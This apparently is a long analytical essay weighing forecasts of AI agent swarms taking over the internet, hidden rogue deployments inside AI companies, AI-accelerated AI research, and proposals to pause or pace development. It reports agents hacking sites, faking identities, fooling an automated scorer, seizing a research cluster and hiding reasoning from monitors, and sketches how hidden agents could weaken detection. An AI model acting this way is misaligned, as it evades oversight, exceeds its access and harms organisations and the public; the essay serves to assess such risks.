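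Anthropic tried to measure how quickly small models might close this gap. In one test, published on 12 October, it ran a small Google model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. It also tested whether models could copy themselves across a simplified network. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process when Anthropic removed some security measures. Models with 30 billion or fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) could do many of the steps but could not reliably finish. Anthropic projected that models this small could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

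Thickstun had said in September that he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. The tests provide some of that evidence. But Anthropic did not show agents spreading through commercial data centers, and a swarm on household devices might need days for some steps. Bailey objected that breaking into the devices in the test network had been trivial. He also thought "self-replicating" was misleading, because many devices shared the work of running one model rather than each holding a full copy.

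Other specialists disagreed about how worrying this was. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that getting a small model to work on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, took the projection more seriously but told Engadget that he would have put the time to be really worried nearer the summer of 2027, which is later than Anthropic's date but within Amodei's window. Replication tests in May by Palisade, an AI safety group, had provoked a similar argument. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that people would soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI, while the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

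### An example with numbers

Suppose a swarm starts with 1,000 captured devices, and each captured device leads to one new capture every five days. Owners and internet providers clean 5% of the captured devices each day. The botnet then grows by 15% a day. It reaches 10 million devices, about Conficker's size, after 66 days, and 2 billion, a tenth of all connected devices, after 104 days.

If defenders instead clean 25% of the devices each day, the botnet shrinks by 5% a day and halves about every two weeks. A modest change in the infection rate or the cleaning rate can decide whether the botnet spreads around the world or dies out, which is one reason a slow botnet could still matter. Anthropic similarly said that a swarm that takes days to infect a device can keep growing as long as it infects enough new ones.

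The agents would run out of easy targets. *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, an essay on the security of connected devices, estimates that hundreds of millions of built-in computers are hard to update. If agents could reach and capture 500 million of them, the botnet would be 50 times as large as Conficker but would hold only 2.5% of connected devices. To go further, the agents would have to break into phones, laptops and servers that receive regular security updates. New captures would become slower just as the botnet attracted the attention of every major government and technology company.

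A botnet of 500 million devices would be a disaster, but it would not be a takeover of the entire internet. It would also be far beyond anything agents have shown they can do. The example leaves out how hard it would be to coordinate so many devices, and July's agents often overwrote one another's files.

### Whether defenders could remove it

Defenders have removed botnets of this kind, including the one with more than 10 million Android TV devices. During the Mirai outbreak, internet providers told customers their devices were infected and restricted them to a short list of safe websites, which worked well. Britain has since banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. These measures work whether a person or an AI system controls the botnet, and Bailey thinks misbehaving agents will still struggle against well-protected devices.

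Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos for this, and the model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. But devices stay vulnerable until their owners install the repair. A large technology company may do so within hours, while a school, hospital or water plant may take years.

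Botnet takedowns still work but accomplish less when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond, according to the security company Trend Micro. It studied the records of a Russian-speaking criminal who used AI to move a working botnet's control system in six minutes. If the agents ran on the captured devices themselves, there might be no control system to seize. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver told Global News that there "may be no single place to shut it down".

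The people who would have to respond are also poorly organized. *Zero Botnets*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that companies and nonprofits do admirable work against botnets but cannot clear the internet of them without help from governments, which have given the job low priority. Governments would presumably change their priorities within days if a botnet threatened hospitals and banks worldwide. They could then order internet providers to disconnect infected devices, though this would severely disrupt the owners' lives and businesses. Defenders might well fail to remove every trace of a swarm, but it seems much less likely that the swarm could keep control of most of the internet against that response.

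### Whether agents would try

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that took over the German wiki left about 18,000 posts there under more than 3,700 identities they had created. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorized messages. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages that appeared in May on RubyGems, a public library of software. By late September Google had confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a security test. Several companies' models have now behaved this way, so at least some of their successors very likely will too.

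In ETV Bharat, Misra and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed careless engineering. If they are right, companies can prevent much of the danger by changing how they train and test models. The forecast would still come true if one company did not.

It is harder to explain why agents like July's would maintain a botnet, since most of them seem to have been trying only to pass their tests. A billion televisions would have been of little use for that. To keep a botnet for months, a swarm would need a goal that lasts longer than a test, so greater capabilities alone would not be enough. July's agents did collect passwords and computing resources for the group. Agents with longer tasks might plausibly collect more of them for longer, but nobody has observed this.

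A test can cause harm outside the laboratory, as one did to Hugging Face, but a developer can stop agents that depend on its computers. To keep running after that, the agents would need to be on computers elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, suggested in ETV Bharat that agents might rent computers from a cloud company, which might not know what it was hosting. "They can't unplug you," he said of the agents' original developer. The cloud company could still shut the agents down once it discovered them.

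Criminals are already using agents to attack real organizations. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers had been using ARTEX, a tool that directs several AI agents, since at least August. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, some break-ins took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, and one campaign stole the personal data of about 67,000 people in South Korea. Amazon recorded agents looking for other people's access keys to commercial AI models and using stolen keys to pay for more searches. This slightly weakens the limit Lee describes, because the attackers no longer pay for all of their computing power, though an AI company can cancel a stolen key. People chose the targets in these cases, so the attacks are evidence of what agents can do in the real world when misused, not of what they would choose to do.

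A takeover requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of a takeover would be about 33%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 3%. The evidence supports high odds that agents will get better at hacking and that some misalignment will continue. A few percent each seems generous for seizing most of the internet and for keeping it. Those are rough judgments, but they put the chance of a takeover well below 1% even if the other three premises are certain. A botnet of tens of millions of devices that survives for weeks is considerably more likely.

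### Cotra's forecast of agents hidden inside a company

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, made a different forecast from Amodei's. She wrote at the end of August that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning they would keep running on the company's computers without its staff knowing. Her six months end around the end of February 2027, before the period in Amodei's forecast begins.

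Cotra also described how this might lead to a takeover. The hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models as the company built them. The company would hand over more and more of its work to AI, until the swarm controlled the development of future models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models. She gave a date only for the agents' ability to hide.

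The shortage of computing power that would be a major obstacle for Amodei's swarm hardly matters here, because the agents would already be in one of the world's best-equipped data centers and would not need to hijack devices such as televisions. They would have to deceive one company's staff and monitoring systems instead of defeating thousands of organizations. The July attack is also more direct evidence for Cotra's forecast, because the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company knew what they were doing.

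On the other hand, July's agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, as Cotra acknowledged. She thinks they could easily have targeted human investigators instead, but an agent would have to avoid the mistakes they made to stay hidden for months. A suspicious company could also shut down its own computers far more easily than the world could disconnect a botnet. Even so, a hidden foothold by the spring of 2027 seems much more likely than a takeover of the internet by the autumn. A foothold would also be harder for outsiders to discover, so the public might not learn for a long time whether Cotra had been right.

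### What would count as a hit or a miss

Amodei's window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. He didn't specify a number of devices or a length of time, so anyone scoring his warning has to choose both. A generous standard would require agents, without human direction, to build a botnet of a billion devices (about 5% of the total) and still hold it 30 days after a coordinated effort to remove it began. They would also have to cause at least $200 billion in damage. If this happened before March, it would still count as a hit, because the danger would have arrived sooner than he feared.

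A year without a takeover would not prove Amodei wrong, because he wrote about what a swarm "could be capable" of. Developers might contain agents that were capable of a takeover, or companies might slow down as he asked. To test the forecast, researchers could run the strongest agents of September 2027 on a large, varied network where human and AI defenders try to remove them. If the agents lost control of most of their devices within days, the forecast would be wrong. If they kept control, it would be partly right, though a simulated network could never show that they could take over the entire internet.

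Some events would be evidence without settling the question. If criminals used agents to build a botnet of 100 million devices, Amodei would have been roughly right about capabilities but not about misaligned agents. A small, slow botnet that no one directed would mean he was roughly right about misaligned agents but not about capabilities. Anthropic called slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster ones that could break into better-protected machines. Its projection for small models runs to the end of December 2026, before Amodei's window opens. If those models still can't replicate reliably by then, that would be a reason to doubt his later date too.

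Investigators would also need to establish who or what was responsible. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, although Mullin was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the aviation agency's problem began when it installed a router, JPMorgan's with a software bug and Microsoft's with too little network capacity. A large outage in the summer of 2027 would raise the same suspicion. It should count toward the forecast only if investigators find that agents controlled the machines and that no person was giving them orders.

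## AI that helps build AI, and the case for slowing down

In giving a window of 6 to 12 months, Amodei assumes that models will keep improving at an accelerating rate as AI helps build its successors. METR later found such an acceleration in Anthropic's internal data. It is much harder to tell how long the acceleration will last, and the value of slowing down depends on what researchers would do with the time.

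### Assistants and closed loops

The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers two situations with different risks. In assisted research, people choose the question and interpret the results, while agents write the code and run the experiments. In a closed loop, AI does all the research, including choosing what to try next and judging whether it worked.

Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Both statements can be true, because AI-assisted research is common but nobody has reported a system that builds its successor on its own. In November Amodei called that fully autonomous process "full recursive self-improvement" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent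 it.

Research could stay slow even after the loop closes, because AI doing all the work might still wait months for computers. It could also become several times faster without a closed loop, if people had excellent AI assistants. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking this second possibility. The special danger of a closed loop is that no person is left in it to notice a fault. Anthropic fears that rare cases of misalignment could compound in such a loop, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder).

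### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose researchers need 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation doubles how fast they can work on the next. The table shows how long each generation takes under three assumptions. Without help from AI, five generations would take 60 months.

| Generation | AI speeds up all of the work | Half of the original 12 months is waiting for experiments | Each generation needs 2.5 times as much work as the last |
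|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 29.3 |
| Total | about 23 | about 42 | about 98 |

If AI speeds up everything, the time between AI generations shrinks so fast that any number of them would fit into 24 months. That is impossible in practice, so something must limit the pace.

One limit is computing power. If six of the original 12 months go to training runs and experiments that AI can't speed up, AI can shorten only the other six. Progress speeds up at first but never exceeds one generation every six months, twice the original pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can go.

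Another limit is that improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if each model speeds up research by more than the required work grows. If each model makes researchers twice as fast but the next generation takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, that generation takes 25% longer, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better. If it took only 1.5 times as much work, it would take 25% less time.

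The waiting time can shrink as companies buy more computers and AI helps design experiments that need less computing power. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly. The company expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

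### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, gives the most detailed account of who does the work. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, had divided the work of a frontier company's researchers into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which is what Anthropic means by "led", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that more than 90% of the work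 had reached at least level 3 and none had reached level 5.

Anthropic produced the estimate by having its own models rate internal records, including Slack messages, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. The estimate also measures a share of the work, not speed, so if the 26% consisted mostly of tasks that people used to finish quickly, research would hardly have sped up.

The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of research progress. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also have to think of ideas and interpret results. If coding had taken half of their time and each result needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding could at most have doubled both their results and their code. The eightfold rise therefore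 suggests that they changed how they work. Thomas Kwa of METR tried several economic models, all of which implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. But Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that colleagues disagreed. One reader replied that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

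OpenAI's figures also show that it uses agents heavily, under human direction. By mid-August its research agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Of the agents' successful tasks over the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

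To try to measure the pace of progress, METR researchers examined Anthropic's data, including test results for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's combined index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

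METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answer such polls quickly, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

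This is the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for rapid progress is useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August had, if anything, understated the acceleration.

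The index may exaggerate progress because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

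### Fast and slow forecasts

In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

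The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress and is skeptical of an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves itself would quickly surpass human experts. According to the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, had forecast a speedup from AI's help of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's later estimate.

Clark's forecast and Erdil's skepticism concern different events, so both could be right. A model might train its successor in 2028, yet progress could still be slow because of a shortage of computers. Todd's projection is the least reliable of these because it extends about six months of data from a new measure. Agents presumably took over the easiest work first, so the remaining tasks may take longer to automate. But agents are also improving at the judgments people still make. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%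 of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

How much more AI can speed up research depends on how close research is to its limits. If waiting for experiments took up half of the original time, as in the table's middle column, Anthropic would already have made nearly all the gains it could. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its conclusion. The past year is evidence against the view that AI would make little difference to AI research, but it doesn't show whether the pace will stop at double or keep rising.

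### Amodei's argument for more time

Amodei argues that AI capabilities are growing faster than researchers can learn to control them. Extra time would be useful now because researchers can study how today's models fail. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous, and they spent it on alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly.

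Much of the support for the first step had come from OpenAI's chief scientist a week earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, pointed out that OpenAI published the post on the same holiday weekend as its data on how AI was speeding up its research.

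Pachocki distinguishes a model that tries to do what it is told from one that holds good values and applies them in unfamiliar situations. Companies have two main ways to train the second kind, and he thinks both are unreliable. They can reward a model for following written principles, but the model may not apply them to cases its training did not cover. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits. Companies can also build on the good behavior a model picks up from its earliest training material. Later training on very hard goals can undo that behavior, because the model learns to reinterpret its principles to allow whatever achieves the goal.

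If training is unreliable, companies need to be able to see when it has failed. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries to reward only the outcome, not the reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki reports that this method is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and the company often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

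Some evidence suggests that safety work is keeping up. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI can also speed up safety research. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, but 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. However, nobody has a measure of safety progress comparable to METR's measure of capabilities. A company whose monitoring is getting worse also has less reason to trust its own finding that a new model is better aligned. Amodei's first premise is probably true, though the evidence for it comes largely from the companies.

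### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The summer's incidents support his view of current models, because researchers now have thousands of records of agents cheating and cooperating on an attack, and can test whether a change in training prevents this behavior.

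Pachocki's post also contains a serious objection to this part of the argument. He thinks that without help from more powerful AI, researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory soon of how models extend what they learn to new situations. He also writes that progress on alignment has usually come with progress on capabilities. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only once companies had built reasoning models. If the next important insight depends on a model that doesn't exist yet, extra time with today's models may produce little.

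This objection applies more strongly to a halt than to pacing, under which new models would still arrive, but more slowly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that safety work needs enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe. Pachocki himself wants to slow down as needed while directing automated research toward alignment.

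METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much time slowing down could gain. If models are two years from a dangerous level at the current pace, returning to half that pace would add two years. If they are one year away, it would add one. The "extra year or two" is therefore about what companies would gain if they all undid the past year's acceleration.

AI companies might still waste the extra time. A company that devotes 6% of its research computing to safety would do twice as much safety work in four years as in two, but it could do the same amount in two years by devoting 12%. Anthropic's 6% figure is conservative, since the company counts work that helps safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, but there is clearly room to increase it. Slowing down without increasing that share would require a large sacrifice for a modest amount of extra research.

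More money can't speed up some safety work, though, because each step depends on the one before. Researchers have to notice a failure, work out its cause, train a model to test the explanation and watch whether the fix holds. Seven weeks passed between the launch of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the publication of the outside investigation, which did not examine how the behavior arose in training. People's attention is also scarce. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person.

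Amodei does not estimate how much the risk would fall. More time would help most if alignment is a long series of problems that researchers can find and fix in current models, and least if the dangerous failures appear only in much more capable ones. A substantial reduction in risk seems plausible to me only in the first case, and nobody knows which case is true.

### What slowing down could cost

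Progress might jump when the limits end. If a company's computing power tripled each year while a rule capped training runs at their present size for two years, its first run afterward could be nine times as large. Researchers would have skipped the intermediate models, where they might have caught new problems. Raising the limits gradually, as companies produced evidence of safety, would avoid most of this, but someone would have to enforce the schedule against companies with idle computers.

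Limiting work on one model may do little to slow a company's overall research, because the company can shift computing power to other models. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analyzed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

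Delay would also lead to more deaths from disease if AI is as useful to medicine as Amodei expects. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay led to five million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than roughly 0.06 percentage points. That is a small reduction for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10%. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely, or that the extra time would achieve nothing, would expect the delay to lose more lives than it saved. The real number of deaths might be lower than in this example, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and new treatments would still have to go through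 clinical trials.

A slowdown by careful companies could also leave less careful ones, in China or elsewhere, with the best models. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. If the leaders went at half speed and everyone else continued as before, that gap would close in 8 to 12 months. It might take somewhat longer, because followers learn from the leaders and would have less to copy.

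Pachocki considers defense the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives, and thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop those agents. But a more capable model is useful for defense only if its developer can trust it, and he warns against letting the need for defense become "an excuse for recklessness". Amodei wants companies to coordinate so that they can slow down without any of them giving up its commercial position or the United States giving up its lead.

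## Pausing, pacing and stopping

People who want AI to develop more slowly are asking for at least four different things. A pause is a halt to some stated part of AI development, for a set time or until some condition is met. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees in July 2026, called for governments to build the means to slow AI down later. Amodei and Altman want pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities now, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Others want companies to stop until someone has shown that it is safe to continue, which is also a kind of pause, but nobody can say when or whether it would end.

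### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers, who included Musk, called on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Inc. Russia recalled this demand when Altman began to talk about slowing down. The demand was more specific than most of what company heads asked for in September 2026, because it named an activity, a threshold and a length of time. But the threshold would have been hard to apply, because nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it. Developers would have had to guess whether a training run would break the pause.

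None of the leading companies agreed to it. Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Park's *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*. This is fairly consistent with his later position. After the attack on Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Inc. Russia adds that he saw the main difficulty as finding a mechanism that would not shut out competitors or look like collusion among the leading companies.

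### The July 2026 statement

The employees published their statement on the day of that podcast. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no speed, date or test for deciding when governments should act. Even so, Gold's CNN article, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Sanders later wrote that they wanted "a pause button".

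An early version of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures, and the number kept growing. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was notably absent. The statement therefore had unusually strong support at the top of several companies, but we can't infer much from it about what most of their staff think, because people have many reasons not to sign a public letter about their employer.

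The signers also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

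The statement can't settle whether AI should slow down, because both Carroll and Sawyer could sign it. The organizers got so many senior people to sign partly by asking only for preparation. The signatures are good evidence that many people who build these models expect AI research to accelerate and don't think anyone is ready for it. They are much weaker evidence for an immediate slowdown, which Amodei asked for seven weeks later.

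### What exactly would slow down

Pacing is meant to slow the growth of capabilities. A company or a government can attempt this in several ways, but each leaves the company free to do something else.

| What the limit applies to | Example of a limit | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | No run above a certain size for six months | Improve its existing models and design better training methods |
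| Capability gains | Test scores may rise only so much in a year | Improve skills that the tests don't cover |
| AI's share of AI research | A new model may not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days | Keep using the previous model |
| Public release | Each finished model waits 30 days | Use the new model itself |

Musk expected companies to slow only the release of their models. That would help against some dangers. For example, if a model is good at finding software flaws, a few weeks' delay gives defenders time to use it to fix them before criminals get access to it. But delaying release would not have stopped the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, or the internal research model involved in Anthropic's incidents.

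If companies hold back their models while research continues at full speed, the gap between what they have and what everyone else has will grow. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that this gap could give a single company a large advantage in hacking or persuasion, or a huge amount of economic power.

Limits on training can shift computing power to other models, as OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra did in August. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls such rules input limits. He thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also that they are fairly easy to game. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes them from safety gates, which a company must pass before it can continue, and from speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht wants governments to prepare all three and use them in sequence.

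Amodei's November proposals include a speed limit and a safety gate. Under the speed limit, a company whose new model is much more capable than the last would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Under the safety gate, the authorities could block the training or use of any model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists both among his five principles for legislation, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators.

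The waiting period would slow AI development much more if new generations arrived far faster than they do today. If a new generation takes a year, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to that time, and probably much less, because researchers keep working with the older model in the meantime. If AI could build its successor in a few days, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26. The rule is therefore aimed at runaway self-improvement and would hardly affect the speed that worried Amodei in September. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger it.

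Hours after Amodei published those proposals, Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and that the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A company could still develop AI as fast as it liked until it reached such a limit. Limiting intelligence could protect people better than limiting speed if the danger begins at a particular level of ability, but it would do less for researchers who need time to study each model along the way.

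Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, call "pacing" vague and propose a narrower meaning. The government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and above what threshold. It would then give companies incentives to move people and computers from that research to safety work and practical uses of AI. Pacing in this sense need not slow innovation as a whole, so someone could support it without wanting to delay AI's use in hospitals or laboratories.

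### Hard cases

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is a pause in one training run, and the company says it will extend the pause if its security and alignment work isn't ready. It is less clear that this counts as pacing. Smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Even without that research, a company that waits six weeks once and then continues at its previous speed would stay six weeks behind its old schedule. Pacing would require a delay with each new model, or smaller improvements from one model to the next.

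A company might also finish a model in March, keep it for its own staff and release it in September. Customers would see six months without progress, while progress inside the company might speed up because computers that would have served customers could run research agents instead. This would not meet the definition of pacing. Anthropic's 14-day rule at least addresses internal use. During the wait, the company won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work.

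A harder case is a company that slows down but keeps its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's motives, but a delay can still count as pacing, since Amodei never promised to give up the company's lead.

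The size of the lead matters more. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its closest rival. If it delays its next model by six weeks, the best available model arrives six weeks late. If it delays by six months, the rival reaches the same level after four, and the last two months slow down only the leader. A leader acting alone can therefore slow the frontier by at most about the length of its lead. A company in third place can't slow it at all by waiting, unless it would otherwise have overtaken the others.

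### Slower than what

Altman promised slower development than would otherwise be possible. According to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, he explained that evaluations, monitoring and safety cases take time and resources. By that standard, any company that spends money on safety is already pacing its development, because it could have spent that money making its models more capable.

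Suppose a company's models improved by one unit last year and two this year, and the company says they would have improved by three without its safety work. It has kept Altman's promise, since it went a third slower than it could have, but it still went twice as fast as last year. Its safety researchers now have six months to study each unit of progress, down from twelve last year. Without the company's restraint, they would have had four.

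Nobody can observe the three units, because they are a guess about what would have happened. Even the two would be hard to establish. METR had Anthropic's internal data but could not rule out that the company's speedup was 1.3 or 3 times instead of double. If its next estimate were equally uncertain, METR might not be able to tell a company that had slowed by a third from one that hadn't slowed at all. Outsiders have even less evidence. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own figures suggested its latest models were on a faster trend, while an independent index from Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August.

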